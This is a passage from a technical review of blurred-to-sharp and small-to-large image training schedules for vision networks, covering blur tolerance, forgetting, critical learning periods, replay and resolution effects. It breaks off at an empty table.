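Forty people also took part, half with faces and half with objects, and saw each picture for a fifth of a second. They could still name more than half of the faces at σ = 12, choosing from ten celebrities. (Relative to image size, this is more blur than Katzhendler and Weinshall used, so their remark that people can hardly tell such faces apart seems too pessimistic.)

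At the end of training, the face network recognised blurred faces about as well as people did. It was more accurate than its control even at σ = 12 and σ = 16, which was more blur than it had trained on. After the first two stages, at σ = 8 and σ = 4, the network could already recognise faces at every blur level tested, including sharp faces, which it had not yet seen. The later stages slightly improved its accuracy on sharp faces and slightly reduced it on the blurriest ones.

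The object network lost its accuracy at each level of blur almost as soon as training moved on to the next. After the first stage, it classified 19.2% of images correctly at σ = 8. After the second stage, which used σ = 4, its accuracy at σ = 8 was 0.37%, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. By the end of training, it was hardly better on blurred objects than its control. Jang and Tong got essentially the same results with VGG-19, a deeper network, so AlexNet's limited capacity does not explain the loss.

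They also followed the receptive fields from stage to stage. The face network's first-layer receptive fields stayed large, and its preference for low frequencies did not change significantly after the second stage. In the object network, the receptive fields began large but shrank to the same size as the control's, and the preferred frequencies rose, most clearly in the second and third layers. The National Eye Institute's description of lasting receptive fields therefore fits faces but not objects. The first two layers of the object network still preferred somewhat lower frequencies than the control's, but this remaining effect of early blur was not enough to make the network tolerate blur.

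Jang and Tong tried several changes to find out what makes faces special. Giving the object images the same average mix of frequencies as the faces made almost no difference. Removing all frequencies above 16 cycles per image from the training images helped a little with mild blur but lowered accuracy on sharp objects. They also tested whether faces differ because telling them apart is a finer task than telling a dog from a car. Networks that learned 116 dog breeds or 52 bird species also lost their tolerance of strong blur, as did a network that only had to separate animals from inanimate things.

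Avberšek, Zeman and Op de Beeck (2021) found similar results with objects when they started training on blurred images and gradually added higher frequencies. Jinsi and colleagues report that this improved accuracy on blurred images and made the networks more sensitive to coarse patterns when coarse and fine patterns conflicted, but both benefits lasted only while blurred images stayed in the training set. Networks trained only on sharp images did better on sharp images.

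Yoshihara and colleagues' blurred-to-sharp network, trained on 16 categories, tolerated blur only slightly better than their sharp-only one. With 1,000 categories it had no advantage, and VGG-16 and ResNet-50 lost more of their blur tolerance than AlexNet did. Shape bias rose less than with blur-only or mixed training. The timing of the schedule does not seem to be the problem, because they tried four initial learning rates (the learning rate sets the size of each change to the weights) and training runs of 60, 90 and 120 epochs, and none clearly beat the original settings.

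If early blur doesn't make CNNs tolerant of blurred objects, it may not explain people's tolerance either. Jang and Tong suggest that people stay tolerant because they see blur throughout life, for example while the eye refocuses, which takes about a fifth of a second. On this account, human experience is more like mixed training than like training on blurred images and then sharp ones, a point Katzhendler and Weinshall also made.

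### Why networks forget

When every training image is sharp, the training loss doesn't measure accuracy on blurred images. A weight change that improves accuracy on sharp images can lower the loss just as much if it ruins accuracy on blurred ones. The model can therefore lose coarse features without penalty as it learns to use fine detail.

A network can lose the ability to classify blurred images while keeping its coarse features. Suppose a network adds a coarse reading and a fine reading, then classifies the image as a cat if the total is above a threshold and as a dog otherwise. The coarse reading is 1.0 for cats and 0.6 for dogs. In blurred images the fine reading is zero, so training puts the threshold midway, at 0.8, and the network gets both right. In sharp images the fine reading adds 1.0 for cats and nothing for dogs, so the totals are 2.0 and 0.6. The old threshold still works,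 but sharp dogs are only 0.2 below it, so training on sharp images can lower the loss by moving the threshold to the new midpoint, 1.3. A blurred cat still totals 1.0, so the network now classifies it as a dog. If training mixed blurred and sharp images, blurred cats would raise the loss at 1.3 and push the threshold back down.

This may be part of what happens in real networks, since Mummadi and colleagues made an ordinary network much more tolerant of blur without changing its filters. It can't be the whole explanation, because the filters in Jang and Tong's object network changed too.

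The same reasoning suggests why faces are different. Jang and Tong found that the face network's accuracy on its training images was already close to its maximum at σ = 4, while the object network was still improving at every stage. With the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gives to the right answer, an image pushes up the score of its own category with a strength of 1 − p, which is 0.01 at p = 0.99 and 0.8 at p = 0.2. A network with little left to learn therefore barely changes its weights when training moves to sharp images, so it keeps its ability to recognize blurred ones. An object network still makes many mistakes, so its weights change more as it learns to correct them using the new detail in sharp images. By this account, an easy object task should also preserve blur tolerance, but it did not in Jang and Tong's network for animals and inanimate things, so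 the account is probably incomplete.

A network can start to lose its tolerance to blur before the sharp stage of training. Yoshihara and colleagues suspect that their network lost it because the last 20 epochs used only sharp images. But their learning rate fell tenfold every 20 epochs, so by then it was only a hundredth of its starting value. Either very small changes to the weights are enough to destroy blur tolerance, or the network lost much of it earlier, as σ fell from 4 to 1. Jang and Tong's results support the second explanation, since their object network lost its tolerance to blur of σ = 8 while it was still training on images with σ = 4.

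Yoshihara and colleagues suggest two remedies from research on forgetting in neural networks, but didn't test either. One protects the weights that mattered most for earlier images, much as a critical period makes the effects of early experience last in a brain. The other is replay, which shows the network earlier images again and so makes the schedule more like mixed training.

### Early blur can help a network learn categories

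Jinsi and colleagues found a lasting benefit from early blur, in accuracy rather than robustness. They trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has over 1.5 million photographs in 565 basic-level categories, meaning everyday ones such as "dog" or "table" rather than a breed of dog. Each condition had ten runs. Blur fell from σ = 5 to practically nothing over the first 50 epochs, and the remaining 250 epochs used sharp images. With greyscale images, the networks that started with blur became more accurate than those trained only on sharp images. When σ fell by the same amount each epoch, this advantage appeared around epoch 25 and lasted to the end. Early blur had little benefit with colour images.

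Jinsi and colleagues then trained the same networks further on sharp ImageNet photographs, which include many subordinate categories. The greyscale networks that had started with blur stayed ahead on both basic-level and subordinate categories. The researchers had expected the benefit to be mainly at the basic level, where overall shape matters most. They suggest that features for recognising dogs in general are a good starting point for learning breeds.

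The study tested the finished networks only on sharp images, not on blurred, noisy or otherwise damaged ones, so a network could show the whole benefit and still fail on images without fine detail. Early blur might lead the network to learn features that generalise better to new sharp photographs, and later training could keep those features while making them depend on fine detail. The study therefore shows that early blur can have lasting effects, but it doesn't support the fourth premise, which is about lasting robustness. It is more relevant to the fifth premise, because early blur raised accuracy on sharp images.

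The benefit also nearly disappeared when Jinsi and colleagues lowered the learning rate during training, as is common. They think this may have improved all the networks so much that blur had little left to add. Their stated weight decay of 0.1 is 200 times the value that Yoshihara and colleagues used, and pulling the weights so strongly towards zero may have held back the networks in every condition. Early blur may therefore help mainly when the rest of the training is far from ideal.

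Jinsi and colleagues suggest that earlier studies found no such benefit because, among other differences, they used colour images and mixed category levels. Colour can't be the full explanation, because Jang and Tong used greyscale images and a fixed learning rate, as Jinsi and colleagues did, and still found no overall gain for objects. The length of the sharp stage may also matter. It took up 250 of 300 epochs in Jinsi and colleagues' study but only ten of 50 in Jang and Tong's object training, which left much less time to learn fine detail. But a longer sharp stage also gives a network more time to forget blur, so a schedule that suits clean accuracy may be poor for robustness.

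### What a fair test of order needs

A fair test of whether the order matters gives every network the same images at the same blur levels, equally often, and changes only the order. Comparing blurred-to-sharp training with sharp-only training can't isolate the effect of order, because only one of the two networks sees blurred images. The table sorts the main comparisons by whether they meet this standard. The face results come from Vogelsang and colleagues and from Katzhendler and Weinshall, and the object results from Yoshihara and colleagues.

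| Comparison | Equal exposure to blur? | More accurate across blur levels |
|---|---|---|
| Faces: blurred first or blurred last | Yes | Blurred first |
| Faces: blurred first or mixed | Yes | Mixed |
| Faces: blurred then mixed, or mixed only | No, the blurred start added more | Mixed only |
| Objects: blurred-to-sharp or sharp-only | No, sharp-only had none | Blurred-to-sharp, by a tiny margin |
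| Objects: blurred-to-sharp or mixed at σ = 4 | No, 10 epochs' worth at σ = 4 against 30 | Mixed |
| Objects: blurred-to-sharp or mixed at σ from 0 to 4 | Nearly | Mixed |

The top row is the only well-matched result in favour of early blur, and recency could explain it, since both networks did well on the kind of image they had seen last. A face network that ends on sharp images can still recognise blurred ones, while one that ends on blurred images does badly on sharp ones, perhaps because it has adapted to images without fine detail. This shows that ending on blurred images is a bad idea, but it doesn't show any benefit from starting with them.

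The bottom row uses Yoshihara and colleagues' mixture with random σ, which tolerated blur about as well as their mixture with fixed σ. If σ was drawn uniformly, it averaged 2.0, close enough to the average of 1.7 over the whole blurred-to-sharp schedule for the comparison to be informative. The blurred-to-sharp network was also trained on its blurriest images when the learning rate was highest, which should have given those images extra influence.

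In a conference abstract, Vogelsang (2025) describes networks that learned to classify video clips in which the order of events matters. Networks that started with temporal blur, which smears neighbouring moments together, learned to combine information over longer stretches of time, and they continued to do so after switching to clear video. They also generalised better than networks trained only on clear video or with spatial blur alone. However, neither comparison tests early temporal blur against the same amount spread throughout training.

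A stricter test would compare two runs with the same block of blurred epochs, one with the block at the start of training and the other with it in the middle, and end both with sharp images. If early experience has a special influence, the network with blur at the start should tolerate blur better, even though it has had longer to forget. If it does worse, recency matters more than an early start. None of the comparisons in the table included a block of blur in the middle.

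## What early blur costs on sharp images, and what replay repairs

In *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017) moved a block of blur to different points in training and measured accuracy on sharp images rather than tolerance of blur. They found that early blur can leave a network permanently worse at classifying sharp images, while later blur does little harm. If this holds, it casts doubt on the fifth premise, because coarse-to-fine training applies blur when it does the most damage. Raj and colleagues disputed the finding in 2025 with a blurred-to-sharp schedule that includes replay. Their schedule made every network they tried more robust but less accurate on sharp images, and in one case the loss in accuracy was larger than the gain in robustness.

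### Critical learning periods

Achille and colleagues tested whether networks have critical periods like those of young animals. To imitate a cataract, they shrank CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels to 8 and enlarged them again by interpolation. An 8-pixel image can hold at most 4 cycles across its width, so the treatment is about as severe as a Gaussian blur of σ = 2, which halves the amplitude at 3 cycles on 32-pixel images.

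A nine-layer CNN trained on these blurred images for the first t₀ epochs and then on sharp images for 160 more, so every network trained on as many sharp images as a control with no blur. When the blur lasted beyond roughly 40 to 60 epochs, the final error on sharp images rose steeply, to as much as three times the control's. In the experiment with the moving block, which used 40 epochs of blur, the damage peaked when the block fell at around epoch 30, in the middle of the phase when accuracy normally climbs fastest. A block that came after this phase had little or no effect.

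Networks that began with upside-down images or shuffled labels, by contrast, recovered quickly once the images or labels were corrected. Networks that began with pure noise in place of the images suffered some lasting damage, but less than with blur, even though a blurred image contains some information about the objects and noise contains none. Achille and colleagues suggest that blur does more harm because the network wrongly learns from it that images have no fine structure.

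They explain the timing with Fisher information, which measures how much a network's answers change when its weights change slightly. Its total over all the weights is

tr(F) = average of ‖∇_w log p(y|x)‖²,

where p(y|x) is the probability that the network gives to answer y for image x, and the average runs over the training images and the network's own answers. A weight that can move without affecting any answer adds nothing to the total. In ordinary training the total rises sharply at first, then falls once accuracy starts to level off, and the epochs when it was high were also those when blur did the most damage. Without blur, the middle layers carried most of the information. With blur until epoch 100, the top layers did, and they still did after the images became sharp. When the blur ended earlier, the information partly moved back to the middle layers. On this account a network has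 to build its detectors for fine patterns while it is still easy to reorganise. The evidence for that is a correlation, though, and a measure that rises and falls with the speed of learning would match the sensitivity to blur whether or not it had anything to do with the cause.

The first layer was affected too. After a long blurred stage, its filters were smooth, and they stayed smooth through 160 epochs of sharp images. Jang and Tong's object network, by contrast, lost its large receptive fields as soon as the images sharpened. Early blur can evidently have a lasting effect on a network that classifies objects if the blurred stage is long enough. Achille and colleagues reported this effect as damage, but they didn't test whether the smooth filters made the network more robust.

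### Whether the damage is permanent

The learning rate could explain the critical period. In the main experiment it fell by 3% every epoch, so a network whose blur ended at epoch 100 began training on sharp images at about 5% of the initial rate. Achille and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed rate and still found a critical period, though a longer one, which rules out the falling rate as the cause. However, they fixed the rate at 0.001, a fiftieth of the usual starting value, so a low rate could still be the cause.

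Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, reproduced the accuracy loss from early blur in a ResNet-18, then reset the learning rate to its starting value when the sharp images began. This almost closed the gap with a network that had never seen blur. Higher restarting rates gave better final accuracy. Restarting at 0.001 after 20 or 40 epochs of blur, well below the normal schedule's rate at that point, made the result worse. The damage is therefore much less permanent than it looked in 2017.

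Pawlak measured only accuracy, so the results don't show whether the network keeps the useful coarse features it learned from blurred images, which is the most important question for coarse-to-fine training. A large learning rate lets the network replace what it learned from those images. It may well replace the useful features along with the ones that hurt accuracy on sharp images, in which case fixing the problem with the fifth premise would make the fourth false.

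Pawlak also compared different kinds of early damage. Moderate Gaussian blur (level five on the CIFAR-10 corruption test's scale) reduced accuracy by less than 2 points even without the reset, while pixelation at the same level reduced it by more than 2. Stronger versions of both caused larger drops. Pawlak used pixelation as a stand-in for the original blur, but it adds sharp block edges that interpolation would have smoothed away.

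Achille and colleagues found that early blur caused larger losses in networks with more layers, and so did *Critical Learning Periods for Multisensory Integration in Deep Networks* (2022), which blurred only one of a network's two inputs. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) finds critical periods in networks simple enough to analyse mathematically, and traces them to depth and the structure of the data. If that carries over to more complex networks, early blur should harm deeper networks more.

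### The Visual Acuity Curriculum

Raj and colleagues' Visual Acuity Curriculum uses blurred images for the first fifth of training (40 of 200 epochs on CIFAR-10), halving the blur each time the stage length doubles. The replay rule described earlier keeps bringing back the blur levels of previous stages, which produces the following mixture.

| Stage | Epochs | Images at σ = 2 (%) | Images at σ = 1 (%) | Sharp images (%) |
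|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 13 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | 27 | 32.5 | 67.5 | 0 |
| Last | 160 | 6.5 | 13.5 | 80 |
| Whole run | 200 | 16 | 20 | 64 |

The whole run contains about 72 epochs' worth of blurred images, 40 before the last stage and 32 during it, even though that stage is nominally sharp. The curriculum added only about 1% to the training time of a ResNet-18, which took 3,768 seconds with it and 3,729 without.

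The next table gives the main results. The last column uses the earlier break-even formula to show what share of the images must be damaged before the curriculum reduces the total number of mistakes.

| Network | Clean error, ordinary → curriculum (%) | Corruption error, ordinary → curriculum (%) | Break-even share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *CIFAR-10* | | | |
| All-Conv | 6.13 → 6.77 | 31.19 → 27.83 | 16 |
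| ResNet-18 | 5.24 → 6.92 | 25.03 → 18.78 | 21 |
| ResNet-56 | 6.55 → 10.37 | 28.67 → 20.37 | 32 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 14.66 → 16.90 | 33.03 → 29.60 | 40 |
| ConvNeXt | 7.07 → 7.66 | 17.00 → 16.39 | 49 |
| *ImageNet-100* | | | |
| ResNet-18 | 13.12 → 15.24 | 53.66 → 49.23 | 32 |
| ResNet-50 | 10.96 → 15.98 | 51.86 → 49.03 | 64 |

Clean error rose in all seven cases. The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 had the best trade-off, with corruption error falling by over 6 points and clean error rising by 1.7. The ResNet-50 on ImageNet-100 had the worst. Its clean error rose by 5 points, which is 46% more mistakes, while its corruption error fell by less than 3. Each ImageNet-100 figure comes from a single run, so the exact size of that loss is uncertain, but the larger images are closer to those a classifier would process in practice. ConvNeXt, which was already the most robust of the CIFAR-10 networks after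 ordinary training, gained almost nothing.

Early blur reduced accuracy on sharp images more in the deeper ResNets than in the ResNet-18 on both datasets, as the work on critical periods would predict. The deeper networks also differ from the ResNet-18 in ways other than depth, so this is only suggestive evidence that depth caused the larger loss.

The curriculum improved the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's performance on most types of corruption, but it did worse than ordinary training on a few, most notably changes in brightness and contrast. Raj and colleagues think the curriculum may remove the sparse details that remain in dark images. Yin and colleagues' explanation, that lowering contrast disturbs the low frequencies, fits at least as well. A uniform change in brightness is a change at the lowest possible frequency, and Jang and Tong's strong blur didn't help with brightness or contrast.

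### Early blur compared with constant blur

Raj and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in several other ways to find out which parts of the schedule matter. In the same results, ordinary training has a clean error of 5.43% and a corruption error of 24.60%.

| Training | Clean error (%) | Corruption error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Curriculum with replay | 6.63 | 17.58 |
| Equal stages: 20 epochs at σ = 2, 20 at σ = 1, 160 sharp | 7.07 | 17.99 |
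| Share of images at σ = 2 shrinks gradually | 6.33 | 20.28 |
| 20% of images at σ = 2 throughout | 6.18 | 18.02 |
| 20 epochs at σ = 2, then 180 sharp, no replay | 20.21 | 23.52 |
| Reversed: 13 sharp epochs, 27 at σ = 1, 160 at σ = 2 | 14.95 | 35.98 |
| All images at σ = 2 throughout | 67.67 | 68.16 |

The fourth row, plain mixed training with no blurred start, achieves 94% of the curriculum's reduction in corruption error (6.58 of 7.02 points) with about 60% of its increase in clean error. The curriculum lowers corruption error by a further 0.44 points and raises clean error by a further 0.45. Even taking these differences at face value, the curriculum lowers overall error only if more than half the images are damaged.

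I would not take the difference of 0.44 between the two training methods at face value, because the same network with the same curriculum scored 18.78 in the main results and 17.58 here, a gap of 1.20. The curriculum also blurs more of the images, 36% against 20%, although fewer of them are at σ = 2. Raj and colleagues conclude that the lower corruption error suggests a benefit from the early deficit. To show that, they would need a control with the curriculum's own mixture, 16% at σ = 2 and 20% at σ = 1, spread evenly over the run, and enough repetitions to detect a difference of half a point.

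If anything, the third row suggests the opposite. That schedule uses most of its blurred images early and then phases them out, and its corruption error is more than 2 points higher than with constant blur. Blur seems to help more late in training than at the start, as one would expect if networks forget what they learned earlier.

Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, blurring between 0% and 100% of the training images at σ = 0.5, 1 or 2, and repeated each setting ten times. Training did not begin with a blurred-only phase. On test images with the same blur, most of the improvement in the loss came from blurring 5% of the training images, and blurring more helped little. The loss on sharp images generally grew with the share of blurred images and was highest at σ = 2.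 These results don't show whether training on blur helps with noise or snow.

Raj and colleagues' own test of duration fits this. They varied the part of training set aside for blur from 5% to 40%, and corruption error fell from 19% to 17.3%. The shortest setting therefore already had about three-quarters of the total improvement over ordinary training. They present this as a test of how long the early deficit should last, but the replay rule makes it a test of something else as well. If a fraction d of the epochs is set aside, then a fraction d of the images in the last stage is blurred too, and the blurred share of the whole run is

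d + (1 − d)d.

That is about 10% for d = 0.05, 36% for d = 0.2 and 64% for d = 0.4. A longer deficit always means more blur later, so the test can't separate their effects. Either way, d = 0.4 is a poor tradeoff compared with d = 0.2, because it raises clean error from 6.63% to 9.02% and lowers corruption error by only about 0.3 points.

Starting with stronger blur also raises error on sharp images. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet-100 had a clean error of 14.18% when training started at σ = 4, 15.24% at σ = 8 and 17.48% at σ = 16, compared with 13.12% for ordinary training. Raj and colleagues report that blur strength affects clean error more than corruption error, which is a reason to start with less blur than they did.

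### What replay repairs

Replay puts blurred images back into the training loss, so forgetting them raises the loss. In Raj and colleagues' comparison, replay appeared to greatly improve accuracy on sharp images. The schedule without replay had a clean error of 20.21%, nearly four times that of ordinary training, even after 180 epochs of only sharp images. This is surprising because one would expect replay to protect tolerance of damaged images but slightly reduce accuracy on sharp ones.

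They blame catastrophic forgetting, meaning that the network lost what it had learned from the blurred images, but this can't fully explain the error. A network with ordinary training never had those features, and its clean error is 5.43%, so losing them all should bring the error back to about that level, not to 20%. The errors look more like a failure to learn, the kind of damage Achille and colleagues described. Corruption raised this network's error by only 3.3 points, compared with 19 points after ordinary training, as though it had kept its coarse features and never made much use of fine detail.

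But the loss came with only 20 epochs of blur, whereas severe losses in their experiments began at 40 to 60. Pawlak's moderate Gaussian blur reduced accuracy by under 2 points. A fault in the run, or a learning rate that happened to suit the other schedules better, would also explain the result. The comparison is also weak because this schedule drops both the replay and the intermediate stage at σ = 1. The nearest schedule with replay has equal stages, also opens with 20 epochs at σ = 2, and ends with a clean error of 7.07%. Either the replay or the gentler transition could account for the 13-point difference.

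The reversed schedule is better evidence that replay is useful. If the replay rule applied here too, 6.5% of the images in the last stage were sharp, 13.5% had σ = 1 and the rest had σ = 2. Clean error was 14.95%, compared with 67.67% when every image was blurred. A few sharp images, plus 13 epochs of sharp images at the start, were enough to prevent most of that increase in error. Like mixed training, replay seems to preserve accuracy on whichever kind of image the schedule would otherwise have dropped.

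### Adding the curriculum to other methods

Some other ways of altering training images improve robustness without hurting clean accuracy. In Raj and colleagues' tests, RandAugment, which applies randomly chosen image transformations, had a corruption error of 18.77% and lowered clean error to 4.97%. AutoAugment did slightly better on both. Either would be the natural first choice over blur alone, though AutoAugment's usual brightness and contrast changes overlap with the corruption test.

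The curriculum can go on top of these methods, and the table shows what it then adds.

| Method | Clean error, alone → with curriculum (%) | Corruption error, alone → with curriculum (%) | Break-even share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 4.14 → 4.87 | 28.90 → 21.99 | 10 |
| RandAugment | 4.97 → 6.08 | 18.77 → 14.59 | 21 |
| AutoAugment | 4.78 → 6.07 | 18.21 → 15.04 | 29 |
| MixUp | 4.40 → 5.68 | 19.00 → 18.66 | 79 |
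| Adversarial training | 6.24 → 9.01 | 16.29 → 15.82 | 85 |

RandAugment with the curriculum has the lowest corruption error in the study, so blur contributes something that the other transformations lack. Combined with MixUp or adversarial training, blur contributes very little and still lowers clean accuracy. None of these combinations used constant blur, which might have done as well with a smaller loss of clean accuracy.

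### Smoothing the network's signals instead of the image

Sinha, Garg and Larochelle (2020), in *Curriculum by Smoothing*, leave the images sharp and blur the signals inside the network. A Gaussian filter follows every convolution, and its width starts at σ = 1 for most networks. On CIFAR-10 the width shrinks by 10% every five epochs, so after 60 epochs it is below 0.3, where the filter does almost nothing. An untrained network's random weights fill its signals with noise. Unlike blurred images, the filters are meant to suppress this noise until the weights improve.

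Sinha and colleagues reported that clean accuracy rose from 87.1% to 90.2% for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and from 67.9% to 71.0% on ImageNet. But the CIFAR-10 baseline is weak. Raj and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-18 is nearly 95% accurate on the same dataset, and in their comparison smoothing raised its error on both clean and corrupted images. As with Jinsi and colleagues' early blur, smoothing may improve clean accuracy only when the baseline training leaves a lot of room for improvement.

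Sinha and colleagues also tried blurring the images instead. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 80.0%, and blurring both the images and the signals gave 84.1%. They conclude that blurring an image takes away information the network needs, whereas smoothing its signals does not. This is hard to square with the mathematics. In the first layer, the filter G acts directly on the output of a convolution with weights w, and convolutions can change places:

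G ∗ (w ∗ x) = w ∗ (G ∗ x).

Smoothing the first layer's output is the same as blurring the image x, apart from effects at the image's edges. Smoothing only the first layer of a small three-layer CNN raised its accuracy from 57.0% to 60.0%, so blurred input helped this network even though it badly hurt another. The difference must come from the networks or some detail of the training, and the 80.0% is not good evidence that early image blur is harmful in general.

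### Do Achille and Raj disagree?

Raj and colleagues overstate the conflict between their results and the 2017 claim that early blur does irreversible harm. Achille and colleagues found severe losses only after 40 to 60 epochs of strong blur. Raj and colleagues' curriculum has 13 epochs of strong blur and 27 that are mostly milder, and it ends with a modest loss, roughly as the earlier work would predict. It also doesn't test whether the harm is reversible, because training includes blurred images throughout. Pawlak's reset of the learning rate does test this, and is a much better argument against that claim.

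Only the schedule without replay gave a result that clashes with the earlier work. In Raj and colleagues' experiments, 20 epochs of blur did more harm than Achille and colleagues found after far longer. Otherwise, the two groups disagree about whether the extra mistakes on sharp images are acceptable. Achille and colleagues tested only sharp images, where early blur has no benefit. Raj and colleagues also tested damaged images, and accepted a few more mistakes on sharp images in return for better results on damaged ones. That trade is reasonable for a ResNet-18 on small images, but constant blur gives nearly the same benefit with fewer added mistakes on sharp images.

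## Training on small images first

Training on small images first is mainly a way to save computation. Developers use small images, which take less computation to process, for most of training and full-size ones near the end, often with little or no loss of accuracy on sharp images. FastDINOv2, by Zhang and colleagues, is the main test of whether this also improves robustness. In that study, small images alone made almost no difference to robustness when the networks compared were equally accurate on clean images.

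### How small images save computation

A CNN's computation is roughly proportional to the number of pixels, so halving an image's width and height cuts the computation to about a quarter. A vision transformer divides the image into square patches, usually 16 pixels wide, so a 224×224 image gives 196 patches and a 64×64 image gives 16. Computation is proportional to the number of patches, N, in the layers that process each patch separately, and to N² in the attention step, which compares every patch with every other. Dividing the image's width and height by r therefore divides a transformer's computation by between r² and r⁴.

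In *RECLIP*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2023) applied this approach to CLIP, which learns to match photographs with their captions and can then classify an image by matching it to category names. They trained on 64-pixel images for 550,000 steps, then on 224-pixel images for another 50,000. This took 9,200 processor core-hours instead of 52,800, and accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 76.4% to 75.4%. The 224-pixel stage raised accuracy from 65.5% to 75.4%.

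The small images don't seem to have made the model rely more on shape. ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings, and ImageNet-R of paintings, toys and other renditions, so the usual texture is often missing from both. RECLIP lost 1.9 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 2.1 on ImageNet-R, about twice its loss on ordinary photographs. Small images are still a good way to save computation. When Li and colleagues instead hid some patches of full-size images, using as much computation as with 64-pixel images, accuracy was 5.4 points lower.

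*EfficientTrain++* (Wang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) increases the image size in stages. Images are 96 pixels wide for the first 20% of the computing budget, 160 for the next 40% and 224 for the rest. With a third less computation, a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet rose from 78.8% to 79.6%, and a large ConvNeXt's stayed at 83.8%. On a dataset about 11 times larger, the method cut training time by a factor of two to three.

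The method also starts with weaker random transformations of the training images and strengthens them over time. The gains in accuracy probably come from this change rather than from the small images. In a separate test on DeiT-Small, a vision transformer, using weaker transformations in the first half of training raised accuracy from 80.3% to as much as 80.7%. Using 128-pixel images in the first half, with the transformations at full strength, lowered accuracy to 79.8%.

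Wang, Yue and colleagues also tried removing fine detail without shrinking the images, by filtering out everything above 40 cycles per image. A blur of σ = 1 halves the amplitude at about that frequency. DeiT-Small reached 80.1% accuracy when they applied the filter for the first 150 of 300 epochs, and 79.4% when they applied it for the first 225. Losing this much detail early in training does little harm, unlike the far stronger blur in Achille and colleagues' experiments.

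Shrinking an image doesn't always remove all of its fine detail. If a program keeps only every second pixel of an image 224 pixels wide, stripes that repeat 100 times across it turn into false stripes that repeat 12 times, because 112 pixels are too few to show the real ones. Common interpolation methods leave some of this effect, so EfficientTrain++ filters out the high frequencies before shrinking. Filtering changes accuracy only slightly. In a short 100-epoch run, *EfficientTrain*, the 2022 version of the method, reached 76.4% accuracy with strict removal of high frequencies and 75.9% with ordinary shrinking. In a full-length run, the difference was 0.1 points.

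Developers of large vision models now use such schedules routinely. *OpenVision 3* (2026) describes about ten epochs at 128 pixels for every one at 224 or 256, and the last training stage in *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) goes from 98 pixels to 448 in five steps. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), adding a final stage at 336 pixels raised accuracy by 0.5 points on ImageNet and by an average of 1.4 points on six test sets, which include sketches and deliberately difficult photographs. These test sets don't measure robustness to common corruptions.

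### When training and test images differ in size

Objects cover more pixels once training switches to full-size images, and CNNs don't automatically recognise an object at a new size. Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fixing the train-test resolution discrepancy* that object sizes already differ between standard training and testing, even when both use 224-pixel images.

In training, the program usually cuts a random piece out of each photograph and enlarges it to the standard size. In testing, it takes a large piece from the centre. If the training piece spans a fraction s of the photograph's width, then

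apparent size in testing / apparent size in training = s × (width of the resized test photograph / width of the training input).

The fraction s averages about 0.7, and the ratio of widths is normally about 1.15, so objects look roughly 20% smaller in testing than in training. Using larger test images corrects this. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of ResNet-50s that were not adjusted after training.

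| Training width (pixels) | Tested at 64 | Tested at 128 | Tested at 224 | Tested at 384 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 63.2 | 68.2 | 55.3 | 23.8 |
| 128 | 48.3 | 73.3 | 75.7 | 69.6 |
| 224 | 29.4 | 65.4 | 77.0 | 77.7 |
| 384 | 12.6 | 48.0 | 70.5 | 78.2 |

As test images get larger, accuracy tends to peak somewhat above the training size and then fall. Most of the benefit of larger test images depends on the random cropping. When Touvron and colleagues used fixed-size crops instead, the network trained at 128 pixels was slightly less accurate on 224-pixel test images than on 128-pixel ones.

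Changing the image size also disrupts the network's last layers. A ResNet-50 averages each of its final feature maps over a grid of positions, which is 7 × 7 for a 224-pixel image but only 2 × 2 for a 64-pixel one. Averages over fewer positions are more extreme. The share of averages that are exactly zero rises from 0.5% to 29.8%, and the classifier was not trained on such values.

The repair, known as FixRes, retrains only the classifier and the last normalisation layer at the test size. This raised the accuracy of the network trained at 128 pixels from 75.7% to 77.1% on 224-pixel images, matching a network trained at 224 pixels from the start, but it saved only 7% of the training time. The saving was much larger for 384-pixel images, where training at 224 pixels and then adjusting took 152 hours instead of 349 and was also more accurate.

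Vision transformers have a different problem with large images, which is that attention is spread over more patches. For each patch, the attention step divides a total weight of 1 among all the patches and a summary token, according to their scores. Including the summary token, there are 197 of these in a 224-pixel image and 3,137 in an 896-pixel image. If one relevant patch scores high enough to get half the weight in the smaller image, the same score gives it only about 6% in the larger one.

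Bruce (2026), in *Spread Too Thin*, measured the loss of accuracy in 11 public models. DeiT-Small, trained at 224 pixels, fell from 79.9% to 41.2% accuracy on photographs resized to 896. Multiplying every score by ln 3137 / ln 197, or about 1.52, restores the relevant patch in the example to half the weight. In DeiT-Small, this recovered 18.8 points without retraining. The median model regained a third of its lost accuracy on these photographs, and none returned to its original level. Modest increases in size are often harmless, since seven of the models were more accurate with twice as many patches as they were trained on.

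A more thorough solution is to train on several sizes throughout, which is the small-image equivalent of mixed training. *What DINO saw* (2026) compares the internal features of models at different image sizes. Only the models trained on several sizes could still separate an animal's head from its body.

Ending on large images may also make a model worse at handling small ones. In *LR0.FM*, Pathak, Marjit and colleagues (2025) tested 66 versions of ten large models on low-resolution images. Models built for higher resolutions handled these images less well, as did models fine-tuned for a specific task. The models also differ in other ways, but the result fits the forgetting seen in blurred-to-sharp training.

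### FastDINOv2

Zhang and colleagues applied small-to-large training to DINOv2, which learns from photographs without labels. Two copies of the network receive different crops of the same photograph, and training pushes one copy's output towards the other's. To measure accuracy, they froze the network and trained a single linear layer on labelled images, a test called a linear probe.

For the first 75% of the epochs, they halved the width of the larger crops from 224 pixels to 112 and that of the smaller ones from 96 to 48. This removes much less detail than strong blur. They used full-size crops for the remaining epochs and added Gaussian noise patching, which applies random noise to the pixels inside a randomly placed square. The table shows the results of both changes together on ImageNet-1K, the full 1,000-category dataset.

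| | Ordinary DINOv2 | FastDINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
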